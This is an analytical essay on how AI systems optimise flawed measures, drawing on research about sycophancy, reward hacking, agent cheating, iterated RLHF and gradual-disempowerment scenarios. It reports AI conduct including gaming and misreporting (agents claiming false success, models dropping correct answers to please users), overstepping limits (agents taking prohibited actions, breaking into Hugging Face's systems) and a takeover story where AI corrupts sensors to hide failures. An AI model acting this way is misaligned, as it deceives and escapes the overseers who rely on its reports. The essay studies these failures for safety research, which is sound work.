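With sycophancy, it is fairly easy to check whether a model knew the right answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly, and still answers correctly when the order of the options changes. If the model then switches to a wrong answer because the user suggested it, ignorance is a poor explanation. Naveed and Fain's results also suggest that the models knew more than their answers showed, since changing the instructions alone raised accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82%. Where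 Huang could read a model's written reasoning, it often still contained the correct position even as the model conceded the point to the user.

Cheating agents sometimes leave similar traces. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. The institute used another model to detect the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the detector may have missed some cases.

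Written reasoning can also point to an honest misunderstanding. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. When models cheated, they wrote out a rationale 72% of the time, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Thaman suggests that models often present an exploit as a legitimate solution. They may treat it as one, or training may have taught them to produce justifications for whatever scores well, and the written text alone isn't enough to tell which.

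The direction of the errors is probably the better evidence. An agent that was merely bad at judging its own work should underrate it about as often as it overrates it. Greenblatt often saw agents confidently report success but almost never saw one admit doubts about the quality of its work. Similarly, if Wen and colleagues' models had only failed to improve, people should have caught about as many errors after training as before, but they caught fewer.

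Greenblatt also reports that when agents were asked whether they had completed all of their instructions, they usually answered at once that they hadn't. This suggests that the information had been available to them all along, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the question hints at the answer, and models tend to go along with hints. Greenblatt mentions that an agent asked to look for issues sometimes assumed there must be one, and once kept asking where it was when there wasn't any. A fairer test would put the same question to agents that had finished and count how many said they had left something undone.

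There is strong evidence that models sometimes give up a correct answer to please a user, and that agents sometimes break rules they have recognized. It is less clear how much of agents' sloppy and oversold work comes from pursuing apparent success, because in those cases the agent often couldn't have done the task well anyway.

### Which faults developers fix first

Newer models seem to cheat less in ways that tests can detect. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is less than a third of Claude Opus 5's, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models had far lower rates than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Progress is harder to judge from Greenblatt's essay. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, mostly because it could work with more text at once, but Greenblatt also saw it cheat much more. That may be because Greenblatt had started giving it harder tasks.

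Developers have good reasons to address conspicuous faults first, because customers complain about them, journalists write about them and researchers can build benchmarks for them. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents collected from public posts. Of these, 43% involve agents that did more than they should have, 17% involve destructive actions and only 2% involve metric spoofing. These percentages are a poor guide to how common each fault is, because people can only report what they notice. Users will usually notice a deleted file, but those who believe a misleading report of success won't know there is anything to complain about.

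Suppose that 10% of an agent's results have an obvious flaw and another 10% have a hidden one. If the developer removes nine tenths of the obvious flaws and none of the hidden ones, the agent does improve, because the share of flawed results falls from 20% to 11%. But ten in eleven of the remaining flaws are hidden. A user who had learned to expect one hidden flaw for every obvious one would now guess that 2% of results are flawed, and would probably check less.

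Greenblatt expects roughly this pattern, with quick progress on easily noticed problems and much slower progress on tasks that are very hard to check. AI companies have some incentive to fix hidden flaws, because they use these agents for their own research and lose money when the results are worthless, but they first have to discover that the results are worthless. The benchmarks may also become less informative as companies optimize for them, and Greenblatt already found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than Anthropic's published evaluations had suggested.

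The pattern would be less worrying if honesty carried over from tasks that developers can check to those they can't. There is some reason to hope it does, because bad habits carry over. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen one accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a different problem. Faisal also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If cheating generalizes like this, training a model to report its failures on checkable work might make its other reports more honest too. But it might instead teach the model to be honest only where a check is likely. To test which has happened, researchers need tasks that they can check but that look uncheckable to the model.

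## How many optimized measures could change a society's direction

An agent that oversells its work mostly harms the people who rely on that work. To change a society's direction, such failures would have to spread beyond the organizations where they start and push roughly the same way. Christiano's 2019 post says little about how this would happen.

### How one failure could feed the next

Suppose a charity asks an AI system to raise the share of its clients who say their lives have improved. The system raises the share by learning whom to survey and how to word the questions. Many donors use another AI system to choose charities, and it ranks charities by such figures. The charity gets more money, while others copy its methods or shrink. A government department uses the same rankings to decide which programs to fund. The company that sells the ranking system judges it by how satisfied the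 donors are, so nobody involved has to find out whether the clients' lives have improved.

Organizations could do all of this without AI, but then the people who ran the surveys would know how the surveys worked. Christiano points out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, and that AI will probably take over this work too.

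AI systems could have this effect without replacing people completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A faster or more capable team can win even if its work reflects human values less well, and such work will then make up more of the economy and culture.

Even a small advantage adds up if it lasts. If charities that optimize for measured results start with 10% of all donations and grow 5% a year faster than the rest, they will receive half of all donations after about 45 years. If they grow 20% faster, it will take 12 years.

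### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over customers, voters or social media users also makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for political candidates and posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source text.

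For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. Another AI model checked the messages for deceptive or harmful content.

The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's.

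| Task and model | Win rate | Problem checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
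| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches also became more common, rising from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behavior increased too but stayed below 2%.

Most of these changes are small. Training Llama on the sales task added about three deceptive pitches per thousand. The abstract's figures seem larger, partly because they are relative increases. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two numbers come from different training methods.

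The test for disinformation was crude because it only checked for figures that weren't in the source text. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. It is also unclear whether the deceptive content helped the models win. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose to 1.4%, but its sales pitches won only 50.1% of the time.

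GPT-4o-mini played all the simulated people, using short biographies, some describing film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, populist language and misrepresentation in sales still increased. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed real people 49 pairs of product descriptions by Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This is decent evidence that simulated customers can predict which pitch people will like. It is weaker evidence about whether deception benefits a seller or candidate, because the participants saw only the descriptions. A real customer can return a phone case that turns out not to be silicone, and a real candidate has opponents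 who check the speech. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented claims. They also observe that AI assistants may do more of the shopping in future, which would make simulated customers quite realistic.

The experiment is therefore some evidence that organizations competing for approval will get less honest messages from their AI systems, even if they don't ask for dishonesty. It doesn't test whether dishonest organizations grow at the expense of honest ones, since no company in it gained or lost money.

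### Whether chasing measures pays

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that most organizations are under enough pressure for this to matter. Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021) describes most key institutions as nearly invulnerable to overoptimization. Voters don't scrutinize laws closely enough to force politicians to optimize them for votes. The largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, so they can survive without optimizing every measure. Governments already regulate finance, health care and education to prevent much smaller risks than the ones Christiano describes. Ngo also thought that innovation drives the economy more than optimizing measures does, and innovation is hard to measure.

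Christiano replied in the comments that he wasn't predicting fiercer competition. Firms, governments and people pursue a mix of goals, some of which are easy to measure. If AI makes those goals easier to achieve, whoever pursues them will be more successful and control a growing share of resources.

Ngo answered that this is true only if an organization's success depends on people who look at the measures. If it depends on reality, chasing measures can be a handicap. For example, a company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for growth it can sustain. Ngo was more worried about organizations that need the approval of politicians who look only at easily measured results. But Ngo doubted that politicians face much pressure to focus on such results, since they ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP.

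Christiano countered that making money, gaining users and surviving over the long term are also easily measured goals. A firm can pursue them without being misled by one quarter's revenue.

Both points seem right, and together they suggest that Christiano's argument is strongest where the people who pay for something can't judge what they are paying for. An organization that deceives itself suffers for it, but one that deceives others is less likely to. A charity with rigged surveys can survive for a long time because its donors don't experience the results, while a restaurant with rigged reviews will have more trouble because its customers eat the food.

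Ngo also distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use in training from the harder-to-collect feedback that shows whether a deployed system is doing a good job. Whole academic disciplines could spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems, and a system that never trained on their findings wouldn't have learned to game them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two kinds of feedback, because developers could collect harder-to-get data, such as 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, and would look for training methods that do well on the more demanding evaluations. He thought the two kinds resemble each other more than either resembles what people really want.

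The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Ngo had taken the 2019 post to be about narrow systems that don't understand the world well enough to plan, and stopped fully endorsing the criticism once Christiano explained that he meant more capable ones. The remaining question was mostly how training generalizes. A system that learns to follow instructions on short tasks might go on to do what people mean, or it might do whatever they would rate highly. Christiano put the chance of a good result, if people really try, between 25% and 75%.

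### A society that judges by results

Christiano described the path from single systems to a whole society more fully in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, AI systems run factories, invest money, design weapons and build other AI systems. At first, people understand the resulting economic boom. Later they can no longer tell a good factory design or investment argument from a bad one, so they judge by results, such as the money in their accounts, the popularity of products and the safety of cities in war games.

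The early failures are easy to recognize. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that everything looks fine. People respond by penalizing results that later turn out to be false, auditing the auditors, and installing many more cameras and other sensors. This works, because the systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually recognize as a problem.

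However, the repairs also make the systems' goals more alike. The adviser, the factory and the drones started with different measures, so their errors were unlikely to coincide. After years of similar repairs, all of them also try to ensure that nobody reports any trouble. They can share this goal while still competing for money and customers.

In this scenario, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but eventually they can't tell real warnings from false ones. In the end, machines disable the sensors or feed them false data, so every report remains perfect even though people are dead or powerless.

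Christiano's story isn't a forecast. He made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also assumed that AI becomes so useful that nobody can compete without it, and that the systems keep trying to make things look good rather than developing unrelated goals. The events take about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought slower progress would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

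Christiano was also skeptical that a real society would be so united. He thought things might instead become a complete mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere and the mechanisms for correcting them breaking down. Society would then collapse rather than drift, which would be a disaster even if the errors didn't all push society in the same direction.

### When institutions need people less

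*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how society could drift away from serving people even if every AI system pursues the goal it was given. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, it argues, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can function without people. Around 60% of US GDP pays for labor, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily.

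If AI replaces most human work, this dependence weakens. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Culture also changes as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Optimized measures are only part of this account. Institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.

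Kulveit and colleagues are more specific than Christiano about how failures spread. Companies can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion in ways that bring in more profit, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Using one institution to correct another may also just move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, that would help with incomes, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

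In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson replies that people who own capital would keep receiving income from it after wages disappeared, and that AI systems could invest it for them. Humans would still have most of the money, so they would remain the main customers for culture, and AI systems would have to produce what people want. Many people could still lose their influence, but Davidson expects a small group of owners and officials to end up with power. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether humans were losing power, and coordinate to stop it. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

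This is a good answer to the claim that well-aligned AI would leave everyone powerless. It is less effective against Christiano's story, which assumes that alignment has failed and in which advisers might be truthful only about things people can check. Davidson accepts that somewhat misaligned AI that doesn't seek power would be a distinct danger, similar to Christiano's "whimper", and thinks it may be plausible.

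Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt these companies' models for customers. People prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy.

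### What would keep the errors from adding up

Ngo also questions why millions of systems pursuing simple goals would push society in one direction, when their effects might mostly cancel out. Whether the effects cancel out depends less on how many measures fail than on whether the failures have something in common.

Suppose 10,000 measures each raise or lower people's understanding of their government by one unit. If the directions are random and independent, the total change will typically be around 100 units, a hundredth of the change if every measure pushed the same way. But if 52.5% lower it and 47.5% raise it, the expected change is a fall of 500 units. A slight shared tendency can therefore outweigh random variation.

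Organizations that optimize different measures are still likely to share some tendencies. Almost any organization that depends on scoring well on a measure benefits if outsiders know less about its failures. Organizations also tend to leave the same goods out of their measures, because those goods are hard for everyone to measure. And if many organizations use models from the same few developers, they may inherit the same faults.

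Some forces counteract this. Companies gain from exposing a rival's false figures. An insurer that wants lower costs and a hospital that wants more treatment will resist each other's excesses. Measuring the same goal in several ways also helps if the measures fail for different reasons. For example, a longer crime report form would lower the police count of crimes but wouldn't affect a survey that asks people whether they have been victims.

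Competing efforts can cancel each other out in one respect and still do damage in another. If two campaigns use equally persuasive models, the election result may not change, but voters will know less than before if both models invent figures.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and collective action. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, sometimes before a technology has arrived. This is a fair criticism of any account that treats society as passive. It applies less to Christiano's 2019 story, in which people fight back for a while, and Kulveit and colleagues do explain how some attempts at correction could backfire. Jedlička concludes that AI's course could branch or reverse, which makes a steady slide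 less likely but doesn't guarantee that resistance would succeed.

Resistance is easier when some institutions don't depend on measures, because an institution with no score to raise is harder to optimize against. A judge can decide a case on the arguments, and parents can see for themselves whether a school is treating their child well. But an institution can lose this advantage. A judge depends on a measure again when relying on an AI summary of the evidence from a system trained to produce summaries that judges like. A flat rule can also help. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system blocked the job, regardless of how many votes the speeches might have won. It had no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

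## Misaligned AI or short-sighted principals

An institution's AI system can work against the public because it departs from what its principal wants or because it follows those wishes exactly. The result may look the same to people outside the institution.

Suppose a police department deploys an AI system to cut reported crime. The system answers the phones, runs the online report form and decides how to classify each report. A year later, reported crime has fallen by 30%, but actual crime hasn't changed. This could have happened in at least three ways.

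**The deceived chief** wants a safer city and believes the figures. Nobody told the system to lose reports, but it learned that long waits and extra questions make people give up on reporting. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, imagines a similar system that tries to keep daily complaints low and gives better protection to people who don't file any.

**The cynical chief** wants low figures, perhaps to win reappointment. The system explains how it will lower them, and the chief approves.

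A police chief wants a safer city and knows that reported crime is a poor measure of safety. But the state gives more money to departments with less reported crime, and neighboring departments already discourage people from reporting it. The chief tells the AI system to do the same, because otherwise the department will lose officers.

Only the deceived chief has an intent alignment problem, because the other two chiefs have systems that do what they asked. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the principal would endorse the result if they fully understood it. The deceived chief would be appalled, while the cynical chief would be pleased. The cornered chief would probably give the same order again but wish it weren't necessary, so it also helps to ask about rules.

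| Chief | Would give the same order again? | Would welcome a rule that stopped every department? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | No | Yes |
| Cynical | Yes | No |
| Cornered | Yes | Yes |

The chief's understanding can't come only from the AI system, or a sufficiently persuasive system would always pass. The answer also depends on who counts as the principal. The city's residents would probably reject the result in all three cases, but the system acts for the police department.

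### How obedient AI could corner a principal

Suppose two cities compete for $10 million in police funding. If both report crime honestly, each gets $5 million. Accurate figures are worth another $1 million to each city, because they show where to send patrols. If one city manipulates its figures, it gets $7 million and the honest city gets $3 million. If both manipulate their figures, each still gets $5 million but loses the benefit of accurate figures.

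An honest city therefore gains $6 million if the other city is honest and $4 million if it isn't. A city that games its figures gains $7 million or $5 million respectively, so gaming brings in $1 million more whatever the other city does.

Whether the cities game their figures also depends on what gaming costs. If it takes $2 million of staff time, both will stay honest. If an AI system can do it for $100,000, both will game their figures, and each will end up $1.1 million worse off than if neither had. AI can therefore cause this kind of failure by making gaming cheaper, even if it follows instructions perfectly.

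### Short-term targets without AI

Company managers were choosing poor measures long before they had capable AI. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 firms and interviewed 20 executives. They asked what a company might do, within accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target. About 80% of respondents said it would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Only 8% said it would change its accounting assumptions.

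Another question described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%, so the project was worth doing. On average, executives said there was an 80% chance their company would take it if earnings would still match analysts' forecasts. The chance fell to 59% if the project would make the company miss the forecast by ten cents a share, and to 52% if the company was going to miss by a wide margin anyway. The 52% figure surprised Graham and colleagues, who had expected more companies to take the project once they had no chance of meeting the forecast.

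Most of these executives sound like the cornered chief. They said investors punish even small misses, and more than three quarters agreed that concern for their own reputation helps explain why they want to meet targets. Many of the 20 interviewed deplored the custom of telling analysts what earnings to expect, but kept doing it because they considered it a necessary evil. Only two worked for firms that had stopped, both after several quarters of losses.

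The survey is limited because only about 10% of those approached responded, the questions were hypothetical, and executives have a reason to blame the market for their own choices. But they were admitting to something unflattering, so the true figures could be higher. A follow-up article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), argued that companies destroy more value by legally chasing earnings targets than recent high-profile frauds had. One executive had pointed out that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision. An AI system that never lied or broke the law could therefore do much of this damage.

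*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) estimates what short-termism costs the whole economy. Using data on around 1,500 US public firms between 1990 and 2018, Terry compared firms whose profits just met analysts' forecasts with firms that just missed. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the firms that just met forecasts, and growth in new patents over the next four years was 23 percentage points lower. Their top executives also earned 3.6% more and were less likely to leave the following year. Terry stresses that these differences are signs that some firms cut research to meet forecasts, not effects of meeting them.

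In Terry's model, a company's owners have a good reason to put up with this. Managers enjoy running a bigger firm, so they spend more on research than is best for the owners, and pressure to meet profit targets limits this spending. When Terry fitted the model to the data, this pressure raised the value of firms by about 1%. But the owners don't take into account that research also benefits customers and other companies. With less research, the economy grows about 0.05 percentage points more slowly each year, and social welfare is about 1% lower.

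The owners in this model resemble the cynical chief, because they would endorse the result if they fully understood it. An AI system perfectly aligned with them would also hold research down. This conclusion depends on Terry's assumption about what managers want. Many executives in the earlier survey believed they were sacrificing their own company's long-term value, and if they were right, the owners lose too. Either way, the estimated harm is real but modest, and it doesn't show that short-term targets eventually make a society lose control over its future.

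### Where researchers place the blame

Christiano accepts that his scenario resembles ordinary institutional failure in many ways. In his 2019 story, people legitimately argue about whether the long-term purposes of AI systems are really so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A commenter, Zvi, asked whether the story just described current events. But Christiano links the drift away from human intentions to unsolved intent alignment.

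Not all his examples fit that description. Investors whose advisers manipulate them are in the same position as the deceived chief, but the shareholders of a corporation that profits by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators may be getting what they want. A similar disagreement came up in the comments when Wei Dai suggested that AI-powered propaganda might make everyone effectively insane. Christiano classed this as a separate problem from intent alignment, and Dai replied that it looked like an extreme case of getting what you can measure. Dai has a point by the endorsement test, since whoever runs the propaganda may be pleased with the result.

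There is still good reason to connect the drift with alignment. If nobody knows how to build AI that pursues safety, even a well-meaning chief can only choose between a system that tries to lower reported crime and no system, and competition can rule out the second option. Unsolved alignment would then help force people to optimize measures they know are flawed.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any of this leads to catastrophe. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* treats Christiano's story as an agency problem, the familiar difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interest. Hanson expects losses from such problems to grow roughly in proportion to economic activity, so the share lost would stay about the same. Carlier and Davidson reply in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that economists have studied situations very different from those in AI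 risk scenarios, so their findings don't transfer easily. That seems right for the deceived chief, who may be supervising a system far more capable than any employee. Hanson's rule is more plausible for the cynical chief, though it could fail there too if AI reduces the effort needed for deception faster than the effort needed for honest work.

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (October 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames AI companies for relentlessly training models on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and the share of simple tasks completed. He also criticizes them for retraining a whole general-purpose model for each new skill instead of building separate applications for separate fields. He suspects that this distorts the model's behavior elsewhere, but says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. He proposes using simpler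 measures that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined fields such as legal work.

Acemoglu also asks whose objectives AI should serve, since the leaders of AI companies have very different interests from American workers or people in poor countries. This extends a warning in Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues' *How AI Fails Us* that the prevailing approach to AI tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite.

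The article's main example, however, is a failure of intent alignment. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that the agents should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. OpenAI may have chosen a bad training measure, but it presumably didn't want the attack. A company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking is a better example of a short-sighted principal, because it may be quite satisfied when they do. Acemoglu draws a comparison with social media companies, which also pursued fast growth and a few narrow measures.

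Another economist, Joshua Gans, replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) that a human always chooses the objective in machine learning, and that AI companies thereby push their choices onto everyone else. This is true, but the person who chose the objective may not want what it produces, as the deceived chief shows. Gans opposes confining AI to safe fields because that would discourage experiments and leave them to a few organizations. He argues that people have learned to manage other people, with all their distortions, and can learn to manage AI after problems appear. That works best for problems people notice, and Gans concedes that they will sometimes miss the biases built into AI.

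Clarke goes further than Christiano and worries that the drift could happen even if researchers solved intent alignment. Clarke mentions this only in a footnote and doesn't argue for it, but one of the post's examples, predictive policing, helps show how. Police departments use software to forecast where crime will occur. Clarke describes these tools as biased against people of color and says that nobody knows how to make them pursue fairness. A department with a tight budget will still do better on its crime targets by using a cheap tool than by hiring staff to deal with the bias. A chief who sees the harm can't easily stop using the tool, because reported crime would probably rise and damage the chief's career.

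In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether this is an example of short-sightedness. He wasn't sure that people who could decide freely, with the long term in mind, would choose biased humans over a biased algorithm if the algorithm meant lower crime and costs. Clarke called this a good point, but added that using such a tool might entrench it or set a precedent for more powerful systems later.

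Shah's question is a useful check on the whole argument, because a flawed proxy can still be better than the available alternative. For predictive policing, the answer depends on whether the tool reduces crime or only reported crime. It also depends on who is asked, since residents of the neighborhoods the tool wrongly targets bear most of the harm.

### What better alignment would change

Better alignment would solve the deceived chief's problem. A system that was really trying to make the city safer wouldn't hide reports, and would warn the chief if the figures became misleading.

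The same progress could make the cynical chief more dangerous. Today a chief who wants to bury reports needs help from clerks and officers, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist. An AI system that reliably does what its principal wants would do neither, unless its developer had trained it to refuse orders that harm other people. Even then, it would probably refuse to falsify records more often than it would refuse to add a few questions to a form. Principals who benefit from a bad measure also have a reason to protect it. Clarke cites Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to introduce new rules.

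Aligned AI would also help people resist being misled or manipulated. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to largely reverse problems such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. A city council could use such AI to compare police figures with hospital admissions and insurance claims. But the council would need access to the data, which a cynical police chief has good reason to refuse.

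Aligning the AI changes little for a department chief under pressure to game the figures. An honest AI adviser would explain that all departments would be better off if they all stopped gaming their figures, and might help them draft an agreement. But if a single chief asked how to protect the budget, the adviser would still have to say that gaming the figures would help. The state could change that by basing budgets on something else or by punishing departments that game their figures. In the example of the two cities, gaming costs $100,000 and leaves a net gain of $900,000, so a $1 million fine would deter both cities if the state could reliably detect the gaming.

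## Whether measures can be corrected as fast as they fail

A fine for gaming crime figures works only until police departments find a form of gaming that the state doesn't recognize. The state then has to notice, change the rule and watch for the next trick. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems show how optimizing a fixed proxy can ruin whatever the proxy leaves out. They also studied what happens if people can step in, and their results are encouraging but depend on strong assumptions.

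### Limiting the system or changing its objective

People could forbid the system to change any attribute its proxy objective leaves out. If the proxy is people's own utility function with those attributes fixed at their starting levels, it equals utility in every state the system can reach (Proposition 2), so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

In the school example, this rule would freeze curiosity at its initial 98 minutes a day. Tested skills already take up the other 22 minutes, so the school would neither gain nor lose anything. If the school found 20 spare minutes, the system could put them all into tested skills and raise utility by about 0.65. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the rule is hard to enforce, because the system must avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things.

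People could also review the system at regular intervals and decide each time whether to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. This doesn't help in the worst case, where the system might sacrifice 1/ε of an attribute the proxy omits to gain a tiny amount ε of one it includes. Running such a system for even a moment could be a disaster. According to Proposition 3, the best result people can guarantee is no change, which they get by switching the system off immediately.

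The more useful results assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy. Under this assumption, Theorem 3 shows that people can choose a safe proxy by including the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where a little more of the resource currently brings the most utility. Close enough to the current state, any change that raises this proxy also raises utility, because resources move from where people value them less to where they value them more.

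This works only for small steps because sensitivities change as the system moves. The gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from relying on old sensitivities grows with the square of that distance, so the gain exceeds the error as long as the steps are small.

Proposition 4 uses this to limit how fast the system can move. If the system moves no faster than ε and people review it every δ units of time, it travels at most εδ between reviews. Utility is certain to rise if that distance stays within the safe zone around the current state. People can then choose new attributes and repeat the process until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

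Combining the two methods gives a stronger result. If the system may trade off only the most and least sensitive attributes and must leave the rest unchanged, repeated reviews eventually lead to the best feasible state (Proposition 5). These results all require smooth functions, utility with diminishing returns and a convex cost function, which means roughly that increasing an attribute takes no fewer resources as the attribute grows.

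### How often the school would have to check

Suppose the school's AI system raises tested skills, *x*, by 0.1 a month from −1, and the school reviews the results every three months.

| Month of review | Daily time on curiosity | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 minutes | −0.51 |
| 3 | 90 minutes | −0.29 |
| 6 | 80 minutes | −0.12 |
| 9 | 66 minutes | −0.01 |
| 12 | 47 minutes | −0.05 |
| 15 | 21 minutes | −0.55 |

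Utility peaks at 0 in month 10. By the review in month 12 it has fallen by only 0.05, so the school can correct the problem easily. If the school then tells the system to raise curiosity instead, at the same pace, utility is back within 0.003 of the peak by month 15. The school should stop there, because the size of a safe step shrinks to zero near the best state. Another three months of raising tested skills would overshoot again and lower utility by about 0.08.

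If *x* rises by 1 a month, utility peaks after one month, and curiosity falls to its floor of zero minutes during the second. The first review comes a month too late. To be as safe as before, the school would need a review every nine days, because safety depends only on the product of the speed at which *x* rises and the time between reviews.

Late data do the same damage as infrequent reviews. If the school's data on curiosity arrive three months late, the school learns only in month 15 that curiosity fell in month 12. By then, utility is below its starting level, even in the slower system.

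The model optimistically assumes that at each review people see every attribute and know how much each one matters to them. Their only handicap is that they can't fit all of this into the objective. Christiano's examples, by contrast, involve goods that people leave out because they can't measure them. But the theorem requires only a judgment about which goods deserve more at the moment, not a precise measurement. A parent visiting a classroom might be able to tell that the pupils have become bored, even without a way to measure curiosity.

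Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the system must also let people change its objective. A simple optimizer would allow this, but the organizations around it may not. A company that does well under a flawed measure has reason to lobby to keep it, and the manipulation it pays for may also waste resources, which violates the efficiency assumption.

### Retraining the reward model

AI developers already use a version of this solution. They train a model against a reward model, collect new ratings of its answers, retrain the reward model on them and start again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested how well this works over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" model stood in for human raters. In each round, it compared pairs of answers that a language model with 410 million parameters gave to 1,000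 prompts. Most of the reward models trained on these comparisons had only 70 million parameters.

Repeated correction helped a lot. After one round, pushing the language model far from its starting point (a KL divergence above about 200) sent the gold score below zero. After four rounds, with the language model reset at the start of each, the score stayed positive at that distance. The reward models also came closer to the gold model, but this improvement leveled off after about three rounds. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every design.

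The correction looked more complete in the average scores than it was. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores and found that the reward and gold models still diverged under strong optimization in every round.

The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original language model each round. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Similar data produced steady gains when each round restarted from the original model. Blending the old and new models worked better on average, but it couldn't fix the worst runs.

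Replacing a measure with a better one therefore doesn't necessarily undo the effects of the old one. OpenAI could correct the sycophantic GPT-4o within days partly because it still had the previous version, but a school that changes its tests can't start again with the same pupils.

The experiment used small models and made correction easier than it usually is. The gold model scored answers immediately, and its scores defined success, so they could not be wrong. Human raters are slower, and Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human ratings can make raters misjudge its answers more often. If that happens, each new round of ratings trains the reward model on some of the errors it was supposed to remove.

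### Removing a fault or its signs

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning.

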